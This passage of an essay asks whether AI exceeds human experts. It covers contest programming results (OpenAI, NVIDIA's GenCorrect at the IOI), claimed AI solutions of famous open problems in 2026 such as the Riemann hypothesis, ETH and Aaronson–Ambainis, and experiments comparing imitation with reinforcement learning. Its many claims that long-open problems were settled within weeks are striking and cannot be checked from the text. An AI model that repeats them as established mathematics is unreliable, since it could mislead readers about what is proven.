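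The score of OpenAI's specialised system in 2024 depended heavily on which programs it submitted. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, picked 50 to submit for each problem and scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Choosing 50 at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal, because it had often written good programs that it did not pick.

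Ficek and colleagues' team at NVIDIA used a method called GenCorrect, which learns from the judge's feedback between submissions. It runs in five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. The system picks ten candidates that differ as much as possible. It repeatedly takes the program least similar to those already picked, sorts the rest into groups around these ten, and chooses the most promising program from each group.
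3. It submits the ten, and the judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. The model writes the next batch after seeing the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs, which the system chooses to preserve what already works, target what does not and keep the approaches varied.

If one program solves the small cases and another handles a special case but is too slow for the rest, the system keeps the points from both, and the next round can try to combine their ideas. On the 2025 IOI problems, where the gold threshold was 438 points, the large version of NVIDIA's model averaged 304 from a single program, 344 after one round of GenCorrect and 502 after five. GenCorrect produced this gain without changing the model's weights.

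For the 2026 olympiad, the team trained the model on worked solutions written by GLM 5.2. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 candidate programs instead of 200. It also wrote programs that generated test inputs and a script to score the results. The system ran every candidate on 100 of these inputs and submitted the ten with the highest scores. In all, it could write up to 1,800 programs per problem and submit 50.

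The system scored 535.4 points at the IOI, against 498.27 for the best contestant and 361.12 for the gold threshold. The team ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, without internet access and with the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants. But the run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. In five later runs with the ordinary version of GenCorrect, the system averaged 521.7, but its lowest score was 495.0, about three points below the best contestant.

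Critics could call generating and testing many candidate programs trial and error rather than better reasoning, since a person who could write and test 1,800 programs might also do very well. But a search can only find programs that the model is able to write. If each candidate had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, 1,800 candidates would include a correct one about 83% of the time. At one in a billion, the chance would be about two in a million. So a solved problem implies that the model had a fair chance of producing the key idea, even if most of its attempts were wrong. Searching through many attempts explains how an unreliable ability produced a reliable score, but it doesn't explain how the model acquired that ability.

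### Whether breadth explains the wins

Breadth of knowledge explains much less of AI's success against experts here than it does on science exams. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam give a model an advantage over a chemist by asking about physics, but the AtCoder finalists had spent years on the kinds of problem they faced. LiveCodeBench Pro also found that people's ratings were fairly even across problem types, so contest programmers are not narrow specialists whom a model could beat by pooling their knowledge.

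Breadth of knowledge could still account for part of a high Codeforces rating. A few techniques are so obscure that even strong competitors may not know them, and some problems depend on a result that nobody could derive during a contest. A model that has read every published solution would have an advantage on those problems, but that advantage is a poor explanation for success on problems that require an original insight.

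Denoising human answers cannot explain the hardest results either. Giving the most common human answer would not help on AtCoder's problems C and E, because none of the finalists had a correct answer. A model might still win by making fewer mistakes and abandoning dead ends sooner, even if each step of its solution is one that a good competitor might take. That would give it a large advantage over people without any single idea being beyond them.

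The human standard also differs between the contests. The IOI and IMO are for school students and the ICPC is for university teams, so "the top human" there is not the best programmer or mathematician in the world. AtCoder's finalists come much closer to that. The OpenAI system solved every problem that any finalist solved and two that none did, so it beat the best human on each question as well as the best finalist overall. This is the hardest of Cunningham's four standards, and the system met it against a strong panel in a single field. However, someone had already solved each problem, because the setter had to know a solution before the contest. The result shows that the AI could solve problems in seven hours that the world's best competitors could not solve in that time. It does not show what those competitors could have done with a month.

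These wins do not show what imitation alone can achieve, because Google trained Gemini with reinforcement learning on hard coding problems, and NVIDIA's model had already gone through outcome-directed training before it learned from GLM 5.2's solutions.

### What contests leave out

Contests reward speed, and more hardware makes computers faster. The NVIDIA team used up to 760 graphics processors at once, and its members say the comparison with humans matched time and submission limits but not resources. A system that reasoned no better than a contestant could still explore hundreds of approaches in the time a person needs for one. OpenAI's simulated ratings remove some of this advantage by assigning the model the median human time, but they do not limit how much computation it uses. A fairer test of reasoning would let people work until they stopped making progress and then compare their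 best solutions with the system's.

The tasks are also short. Codeforces contests usually last two or three hours, and the AtCoder algorithm final lasted seven hours. Contestants receive a precise question that they know has an answer. They don't have to decide which question is worth asking, keep track of a project for months or work with anyone outside their team.

Automatic checking matters most for the search methods. A computer can run a program on thousands of inputs and return an exact verdict, so a system can still succeed after hundreds of wrong attempts. Ficek and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of this feedback limits how much search helps. The IOI reports a score for each subtask, and on its 2025 problems the large model improved through all five rounds, gaining 158 points in total. The ICPC reports only whether a program passed, and on its problems the same model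 went from 9.0 to 9.6 solved by the second round and then stopped improving. Where nobody can check an answer quickly, as in much of science and most policy decisions, generating more candidates would help only as far as the system could judge them itself.

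## Problems that no human had solved

An AI that solves a problem capable people have tried and failed to solve has beaten the best human in the whole field on that problem, and it had no specialist's answer to reproduce. It might still have succeeded by combining what different people knew, or by trying many more approaches than anyone had time for.

### When "open" meant that nobody had found the paper

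In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained solutions.

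In this case, a literature search was mistaken for discovery. Other mathematicians had already written the solutions, and GPT-5's advantage over Bloom was that it could search more papers than he had read. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because a proof can be correct without being new.

Two Epoch AI collections try to deal with this. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer, and a computer program can check any proposed answer. In March 2026, Epoch AI confirmed the first solution, which people had obtained with GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem was about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Bloom helped to build the other collection, the 68 open Erdős problems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). With so small a sample, Astra's true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from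 under 1% to about 10%.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

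Many of the 372 problems were probably obscure. The table lists seven famous ones that AI settled that autumn, some in later releases.

| Problem | Open since | Question | Answer from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Do all the important zeros of a certain function, which govern the spacing of primes, lie on one line? | Yes (Anthropic's Claude with a mathematician) |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | late 1960s | How fast must the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grow with their size? | As the power 9/4 (OpenAI) |
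| VP versus VNP | late 1970s | Is the permanent, a close relative of the determinant, much harder to calculate? | Yes (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Local smoothing | 1991 | How sharply can waves focus? | No more than the conjecture allows (OpenAI) |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | Does a basic logic puzzle always need exponential time? | No (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Unique Games | 2002 | Are many optimisation problems hard even to solve approximately? | Yes (OpenAI) |
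| Aaronson–Ambainis | 2008 | Do exponential quantum speedups on yes-or-no questions need inputs with special structure? | Yes (Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model) |

### Inside the Aaronson–Ambainis proof

People came to understand the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within days of its announcement, so it gives the clearest view of how an AI's argument relates to what people already knew. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits after looking at it *T* times. Its probability of answering yes is then a polynomial *p* in the bits, with values between 0 and 1 and a degree *d* of at most 2*T*. The influence of bit *i* is the average squared change in *p* when that bit flips:

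Inf*ᵢ*(*p*) = E[(*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* with bit *i* flipped))²].

In an example from Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), *p* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. The influence of bit 4 is 0.5² = 0.25, and the influence of bit 3 is 0.01. Bits 1 and 2 each have an influence of 0.02, because flipping one changes *p* only when the other is 1.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of Var(*p*)/*d*, however long the string is, where Var(*p*) measures how much *p* varies. If so, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into *p*, and repeat until *p* is nearly constant. It can then estimate how often the quantum computer would output yes, using only polynomially more looks at the string than the quantum computer needs.

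Experts had tried hard to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson names Ryan O'Donnell and Guy Kindler among many who had attempted it, and says he once got Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, to spend an hour or two on it. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that some graduate students and specialists built their whole research programmes around the problem. The paper with the new proof, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), lists special cases that people had settled. For polynomials in general, however, the best guarantee still shrank exponentially with the degree, as it had since 2007.

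A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture by the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains how the proof works and traces each part to its sources.

The proof starts from fractional certificates. For each input *x*, a certificate gives every bit a weight so that, for any input *y*, the bits where *y* differs from *x* have a total weight of at least |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)|. The certificate's size is the sum of all its weights. For a majority vote of *n* bits that are all 1, at least half the bits must flip to change the result, so a weight of 2/*n* on each bit is enough, and the size is only 2. People had already shown that a polynomial of degree *d* has certificates of size at most about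 *d*².

Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had connected certificates to the conjecture in 2023. They proposed to show that a function has an influential bit whenever its yes-inputs all have small certificates, but this is false. Divide a million bits into groups of 16, and let the answer be yes if any group is all 1s. The 16 bits of one such group certify any yes-input, but flipping any one bit changes the answer on only about one input in 85,000. In larger versions of this example, the influence falls faster than any fixed power of the certificate's size.

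The AI's proof uses a different inequality. For a yes-or-no function *f* whose certificate at *x* costs *c*(*x*),

max*ᵢ* Inf*ᵢ*(*f*) ≥ 4 × E[**1**(*f*(*x*) = 1)/*c*(*x*)] × E[**1**(*f*(*x*) = 0)/*c*(*x*)],

where **1**(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This survives the example above because it also counts the no-inputs, whose certificates are expensive. Certifying a no means showing that each of the 62,500 groups contains a 0.

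The inequality also averages over the inputs, which Blanc and colleagues identify as the new ingredient. The proof applies the inequality to *p* by picking a threshold *t* and testing whether *p*(*x*) is above it. Inputs with *p*(*x*) very close to *t* have extremely large certificates, which would make a bound based on the largest certificate useless but hardly affect one based on the average. Known results already gave a worst-case version, but nobody had the averaged one, even for ordinary certificates.

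To prove the inequality, the AI reduced it to a matching problem. Each yes-input *x* must be matched to a destination *z* that is also a yes-input and should be as close as possible to the opposite of *x* (the string with every bit flipped). For each bit, the number of yes-inputs whose destination leaves that bit unflipped must not exceed the number whose answer changes when that bit alone flips. An easy way to do this is to start from *x* and flip each bit in order, skipping any flip that would turn a yes into a no.

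The problem is harder because each *x* also comes with a set of bits that its destination *must* flip. Suppose there are two bits and the yes-inputs are 00, 10 and 11. Starting from 10, the easy method flips the first bit to reach 00 and then skips the second, because 01 is a no-input. But if 10 has to flip its second bit, its destination must be 11. With millions of inputs, the choice of destinations has to satisfy all of these requirements at once without exceeding the limit on any bit. Blanc and colleagues know of no proof along the lines of the easy method.

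The decisive step was to use determinants. The determinant of a square matrix is a sum of products, one for each way of pairing every row with a different column. Roughly speaking, if the rows and columns stand for yes-inputs and forbidden destinations have zero entries, a nonzero determinant guarantees that a permitted pairing exists, without anyone having to construct it. In another version from the same month, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), the determinant cannot be zero because the product of the diagonal entries has a higher degree than any other product, so the other products cannot cancel it.

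The AI's matching lemma generalises one that David Reimer published in 2000 while proving a conjecture about how likely two events are to happen for separate reasons. Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth used Reimer's lemma in 2011 to settle another question about random inputs. The AI's proof therefore combined and extended known tools, none of them from a distant field. Saks co-wrote the 2011 paper, an early paper on fractional certificates, and the 2005 paper whose inequality implies the conjecture for yes-or-no functions. At least one person therefore already knew most of the areas the proof required, although he may not have worked on the conjecture.

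One reason to discount the win a little is that human experts may have had all the parts in a convenient form for only a few months. Lovett and Zhang's bound on certificate costs grew with the number of bits, while the clean *d*² bound comes from a 2026 paper. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years.

Experts also found the proof easy to digest. Blanc and colleagues received it before the announcement and put their exposition online within three days of the announcement. They simplified the argument but got a weaker guarantee, with *d*¹² in the denominator where the original has *d*⁶. Specialists could absorb and shorten the proof this quickly, so it contains ideas they can use, and it did not depend on being too long for a person to follow.

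### The logic puzzle that does not need exponential time

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* on–off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. People had found shortcuts, but the exponent remained proportional to *n*. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no shortcut could avoid this. Even an algorithm that took 2^(0.01*n*) steps would be consistent with their hypothesis. Refuting it requires reducing the exponent to a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*.

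Two companies' models found such algorithms. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports an algorithm that also counts all the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input, ten days before OpenAI published its own refutation. Neither model could have taken its proof from the other company's published one, and two successes make a fluke unlikely.

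According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group wrote a clearer one before publication. They also planned a fully readable proof, an online review before the end of the year and a meeting in 2027. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that other researchers produced simpler proofs within days.

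The new algorithms have no practical use yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster version simply tries every setting unless there are at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. That doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns how the work grows as *n* goes to infinity, but it may partly explain why people had missed it, since no experiment on a real computer could have hinted that such an algorithm existed.

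It is also less clear here than for Aaronson–Ambainis how hard people had tried. Researchers had used the hypothesis as a foundation for nearly 30 years, and people who believe an assumption have little reason to spend a career trying to disprove it. A model that tries hundreds of problems at low cost can also work on the unpopular side of a question, but this advantage has as much to do with low cost as with better reasoning.

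### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean code long, that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked four things that Buzzard had set out on his blog eight days earlier: that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and no other, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean.

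People had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, so lack of effort cannot explain why it was unsolved. In August, an unreleased Claude model also failed to prove it, producing only a related result about the zeros, which Anthropic presented as evidence that AI can extend mathematicians' ideas. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to proof than before. Mathematicians had long known only that every relevant zero is less than 1/2 from the line. Less than three months after the Claude result, AI had shown that the distance is at most 3/8, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had then proved the hypothesis in full.

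People contributed much more to this proof than to the others. By Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The annotated reading list in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) contrasts these months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which took one prompt. Because a human expert chose which ideas to combine, the proof is stronger evidence about what a specialist and an AI can do together than about the AI's reasoning on its own.

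Nobody can yet say how much of the proof is new. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is consistent with enormous breadth. But the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 30 pages a day would take about 23 years. Tao describes a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean, and places this one at the Lean end.

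A proof of this length shows at least superhuman stamina, since no mathematician could have kept so many steps correct without a computer. If people compress it to a few hundred pages, the shorter version will show whether it had a central insight that number theorists had missed. If they can't, the proof may have been within reach of anyone with Alpöge's plan and an unlimited supply of patient assistants.

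### New tools and wrong majorities

The Unique Games proof is the best candidate for a new tool. OpenAI released it in October along with other proofs. Aaronson (2026) discussed the release in *The Mathocalypse* the next day, when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She said on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant.

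Moshkovitz found what she called "a completely new bizarre code" at the center of the paper. A code here is a way of writing out information with so much redundancy that a few random checks can detect errors. Researchers on this problem normally use a few standard codes, such as the long code and the short code, but OpenAI's model built a different one recursively. Moshkovitz suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. These were her first impressions, but she knew the standard tools as well as anyone, and what she described was not a rearrangement of them.

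Another result went against what many experts believed. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^*ω* steps. The method taught in school gives *ω* = 3, and Strassen lowered this to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that *ω* was 2. But Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in October that *ω* is at most 9/4 and in November that it is at least 9/4, so it is exactly 9/4. He had not expected proving that *ω* is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in computer science.

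Denoising cannot produce a result like that, because a model that gave the crowd answer would have given 2. Such a model would also have affirmed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the field had adopted as an assumption, and probably the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. Alpöge disproved the conjecture with Claude Fable 5 in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In each case the model had to depart from the human consensus, which an imitator at a low temperature would never do by default.

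The local smoothing conjecture shows how quickly a model can go beyond recent human progress. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that its models found a proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The theorem implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture, about how little room someone needs to turn a needle, had been settled in three dimensions only in 2025. The methods people developed for that proof may have helped the models, so those people could deserve some of the credit. But other experts had the same methods for just as long.

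Competing laboratories have also begun to reach the same results within hours of each other. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day, 23 November. The proofs give different lower bounds on the size of the calculation, so OpenAI did not just restate Anthropic's result. A single success might come from one lucky run among thousands, but repeated successes on the same famous problems by models from different companies show that the strongest systems share this ability.

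### A record that stretched an old method

An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A finite number of its rational solutions generate all the others, and its rank counts the independent generators that each produce infinitely many solutions. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

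No person knew this fact before, so it meets the same standard as the proofs, but it is weak evidence of better reasoning because the searches extended an approach that someone had already found. The question mathematicians most want to answer, whether ranks have any limit, is still open. A record search gets a clear signal each time it finds a better curve, but no amount of searching can replace the argument needed for a proof about all curves.

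Most open problems are probably still beyond the models, as the 68 Erdős problems and the failures among OpenAI's 4,000 suggest. These failures alone don't show whether the models rely on breadth or reasoning, because people fail at most open problems too. But a model that has read every relevant paper still fails most of the time, so something beyond access to facts must separate the problems it solves from those it doesn't.

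### Recombination and reasoning

Sceptics can accept all of these results and still deny that they show superior reasoning. In the cases that anyone has traced, the ideas behind the result came from people. Physical Superintelligence credits the ideas of Lovett, Zhang and Reimer, and the Riemann proof uses half a century of number theory. On this view, a model has perfect recall and can keep working indefinitely, and what looks like insight is skill generalization. The information scientist Don Swanson showed in 1986 that combining published work can produce new ideas without any unusual reasoning. He noticed that one set of medical papers described what fish oil does to blood and another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two sets did not cite each other, but he connected them and proposed fish oil as a treatment.

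People also make discoveries by combining existing ideas. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem by using a link between elliptic curves and modular forms that others had conjectured decades earlier. Aaronson and Ambainis themselves combined a 1998 result about quantum algorithms with the study of influence. If combining existing ideas doesn't count as reasoning, very little human mathematics does either. Choosing which ideas to combine is often the hard part, because there are far more combinations than anyone could try.

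We can separate these cases by asking whether a competent person given the same facts would reach the same result. Swanson's two sets of papers had different readers, and anyone who had read both might have seen the connection. In the Aaronson–Ambainis case, specialists already knew the parts. Lovett and Zhang had proposed the certificate route, Reimer's lemma was familiar in the same field, and Blanc's group had proved a special case of the consequence for quantum speedups in August. So specialists more or less had the same facts, and none of them had found the proof. Blanc and colleagues told Physical Superintelligence that the proof brings everything together "in a rather magical way".

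That favours better reasoning, but time complicates the comparison. Experts have classes to teach and other problems to work on, and Tao spent an hour or two on the conjecture. Physical Superintelligence ran instances of a model for three days and used Lean to reject every false step. If those instances did as much work as a team of mathematicians could in ten years, the machine may have reasoned more than they do, but no better. Keller and Klein's failed proof also shows how much errors set back people who have no automatic checker. A fairer comparison would give a group of specialists the same tools and count the hours, including those the machine spent on failures.

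### What open problems imply for the ceiling

If recombination is not superior reasoning, the imitation ceiling may still hold for the quality of each step of thought, but it does not limit what AI systems achieve, because they have now answered questions that whole fields had failed to answer. Anyone who uses the ceiling to predict that AI will stay near human ability has to explain why a system with human-quality steps, all of human knowledge and much more working time would stop there.

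If recombination is reasoning, AI has passed the best humans in parts of mathematics. Critics might still restrict this claim to problems that people had already posed, which is fair. People wrote down every question in the table, decided that it mattered and built most of the theory around it, so these results give little evidence about whether a model could found a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes's hardest example, inventing science and industry from nothing, remains untested. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can solve major problems, but called solving them only a proxy for understanding.

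On either reading, the proofs may not come from imitation alone, because outcome-directed training can reward a model for writing proofs that Lean accepts. A model that learned only from human text and then proved one of these theorems would refute Byrnes's claim that imitation levels off, but none of these proofs came from such a model.

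## Training experiments that separate imitation from learning by outcome

Researchers can change only a model's training to find out how much of its ability comes from imitation and how much from outcome-directed training.

### The clean test in Go

The clearest experiment of this kind, reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), trained two neural networks with the same design on the board game Go. One learned to predict the moves of expert human players. The other, AlphaGo Zero, saw no human games and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Before each move, it searched through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its own estimates of which moves were good and who was winning. The search usually found better moves than the network would have picked on its own, so the researchers trained the network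 to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" warns in its introduction that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it.

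This is a clean test because the two networks differed in what they learned from, and the rules of Go decide who wins. It shows that learning from wins went further than imitation. It doesn't show that imitation can't exceed the level of its sources, because the chess models trained on weak players had played better than those players.

A third program, AlphaGo Master, is a closer parallel to today's language models. It used AlphaGo Zero's learning method but also human games and some hand-designed inputs. Master beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero. Human data may have made Master somewhat weaker, but it did not keep the program at human level once it was learning from wins.

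Nobody can run the AlphaGo Zero half of this experiment, training without human examples, on a language model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that a language model can produce vastly more sequences than there are lines of play in Go. A model that started by producing random text would almost never write anything worth rewarding. Developers therefore start with a model that already imitates people, and during outcome-directed training it mostly tries what its pretraining makes likely. The best available substitute is to compare the same model before and after that training.

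### What happens when the untrained model gets more attempts

Yue and colleagues made this comparison using pass@k with large values of *k*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two test problems, and after outcome-directed training it has a 60% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second.

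| Attempts per problem | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Judged on one attempt per problem, the trained model seems fifteen times better than the original. But the original solves more problems when each model gets 256 attempts, because training made one solution reliable and eliminated the other.

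The real results were less extreme but followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems and tested it on other problems from the same collection.

| Steps of outcome-directed training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
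| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The study found the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual problems as well as mathematics. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the rewarded model solved 19 problems across its attempts, and the original model solved the same 19 and four more.

A model given many attempts could also reach a right answer by guessing. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model got right. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. The researchers concluded that outcome-directed training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and does not give it new ways to reason.

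A later experiment on a smaller model supports them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, the paper found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

Yue and colleagues found that one method, distillation, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. In a recent example from NVIDIA, Ficek and colleagues report that their smaller model's average score from one attempt per problem on the 2025 informatics olympiad rose from 130 to 280 after it learned from another model's solutions, and then only to 291 after outcome-directed training. If the stronger model got its skill from rewards, the model that imitates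 it gains an ability that did not come from human text alone.

### Experiments that found new abilities

Part of the reason the training adds so little is arithmetic. In the usual method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt counts for or against a way of answering according to

(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so the model shifts towards whatever the successful attempt did. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is what happens with problems beyond a model's reach. In its tests on five models, ordinary outcome-directed training lowered the share of problems solved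 within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. When each model was first shown a few worked solutions to problems near the edge of its ability, the share rose by 9.8 points. But those solutions came from a teacher model, so the models got the new ideas by imitation, and rewards then made their use of those ideas reliable.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a teacher to solve puzzles it could not solve before. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and wrote its puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The model, which had 4 billion parameters, initially solved none of the test puzzles in one family in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed. For about 100 steps, the researchers instead gave partial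 credit for each test case passed, and then they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

No human text contained solutions in this language, so the model could not have been recalling them. But it had learned one kind of puzzle, and its skill had limits. In a separate set of problems about bouncing balls, models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had learned separately, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of idea. Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which prolonged training helped on puzzles the starting model did poorly on.

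*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the Go comparison. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters with rules for shortening them, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single-rule steps. It then had to reduce long strings to a target letter. On the harder problems, the single steps would not fit within its length limit, so it could succeed only by finding valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

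The researchers trained one copy of the model with rewards and another to imitate its own successful attempts. The imitator improved faster at first and then levelled off, while the rewarded copy kept improving. On the two hardest levels, the original model had solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but the rewarded copy solved problems within 16 attempts. Both copies tried plenty of shortcuts, but many of the imitator's were invalid. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and the imitator copied the whole attempt. The rewarded copy also learned from failures, so it dropped steps that were more common in failures than in successes.

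The result also held in a model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logic circuits. In tests on nine circuits, the model correctly used one shortcut on seven, although its training had neither demonstrated nor required that shortcut. Still, the length limit created much of the difficulty, and the original models might have solved the same problems the slow way if they had been allowed longer answers.

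These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, its chance on a single attempt is 37%. By the pass@k test, this is a new ability, although the model could already do each step. Training could therefore make long problems solvable in practice just by making existing skills more reliable.

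### What is known about the strongest models

No comparable test of a frontier model seems to be public. Researchers would need the version from before outcome-directed training, which the leading companies generally don't release. The test also requires a lot of computation, which is partly why Ficek and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their 30-billion-parameter model but not on their 550-billion-parameter one.

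The small experiments are a weak guide to how much rewards add to frontier models. Frontier developers can train for much longer and on many more kinds of problem, so rewards may add more than Yue and colleagues found. But a much larger pretrained model also starts with a wider range of abilities, so rewards may have less to add.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote in a blog post quoted by Scientific American that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extend the argument to AI in general. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie outside existing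 human data. To reach them, they argue, an AI has to act, observe what happens and learn from the results.

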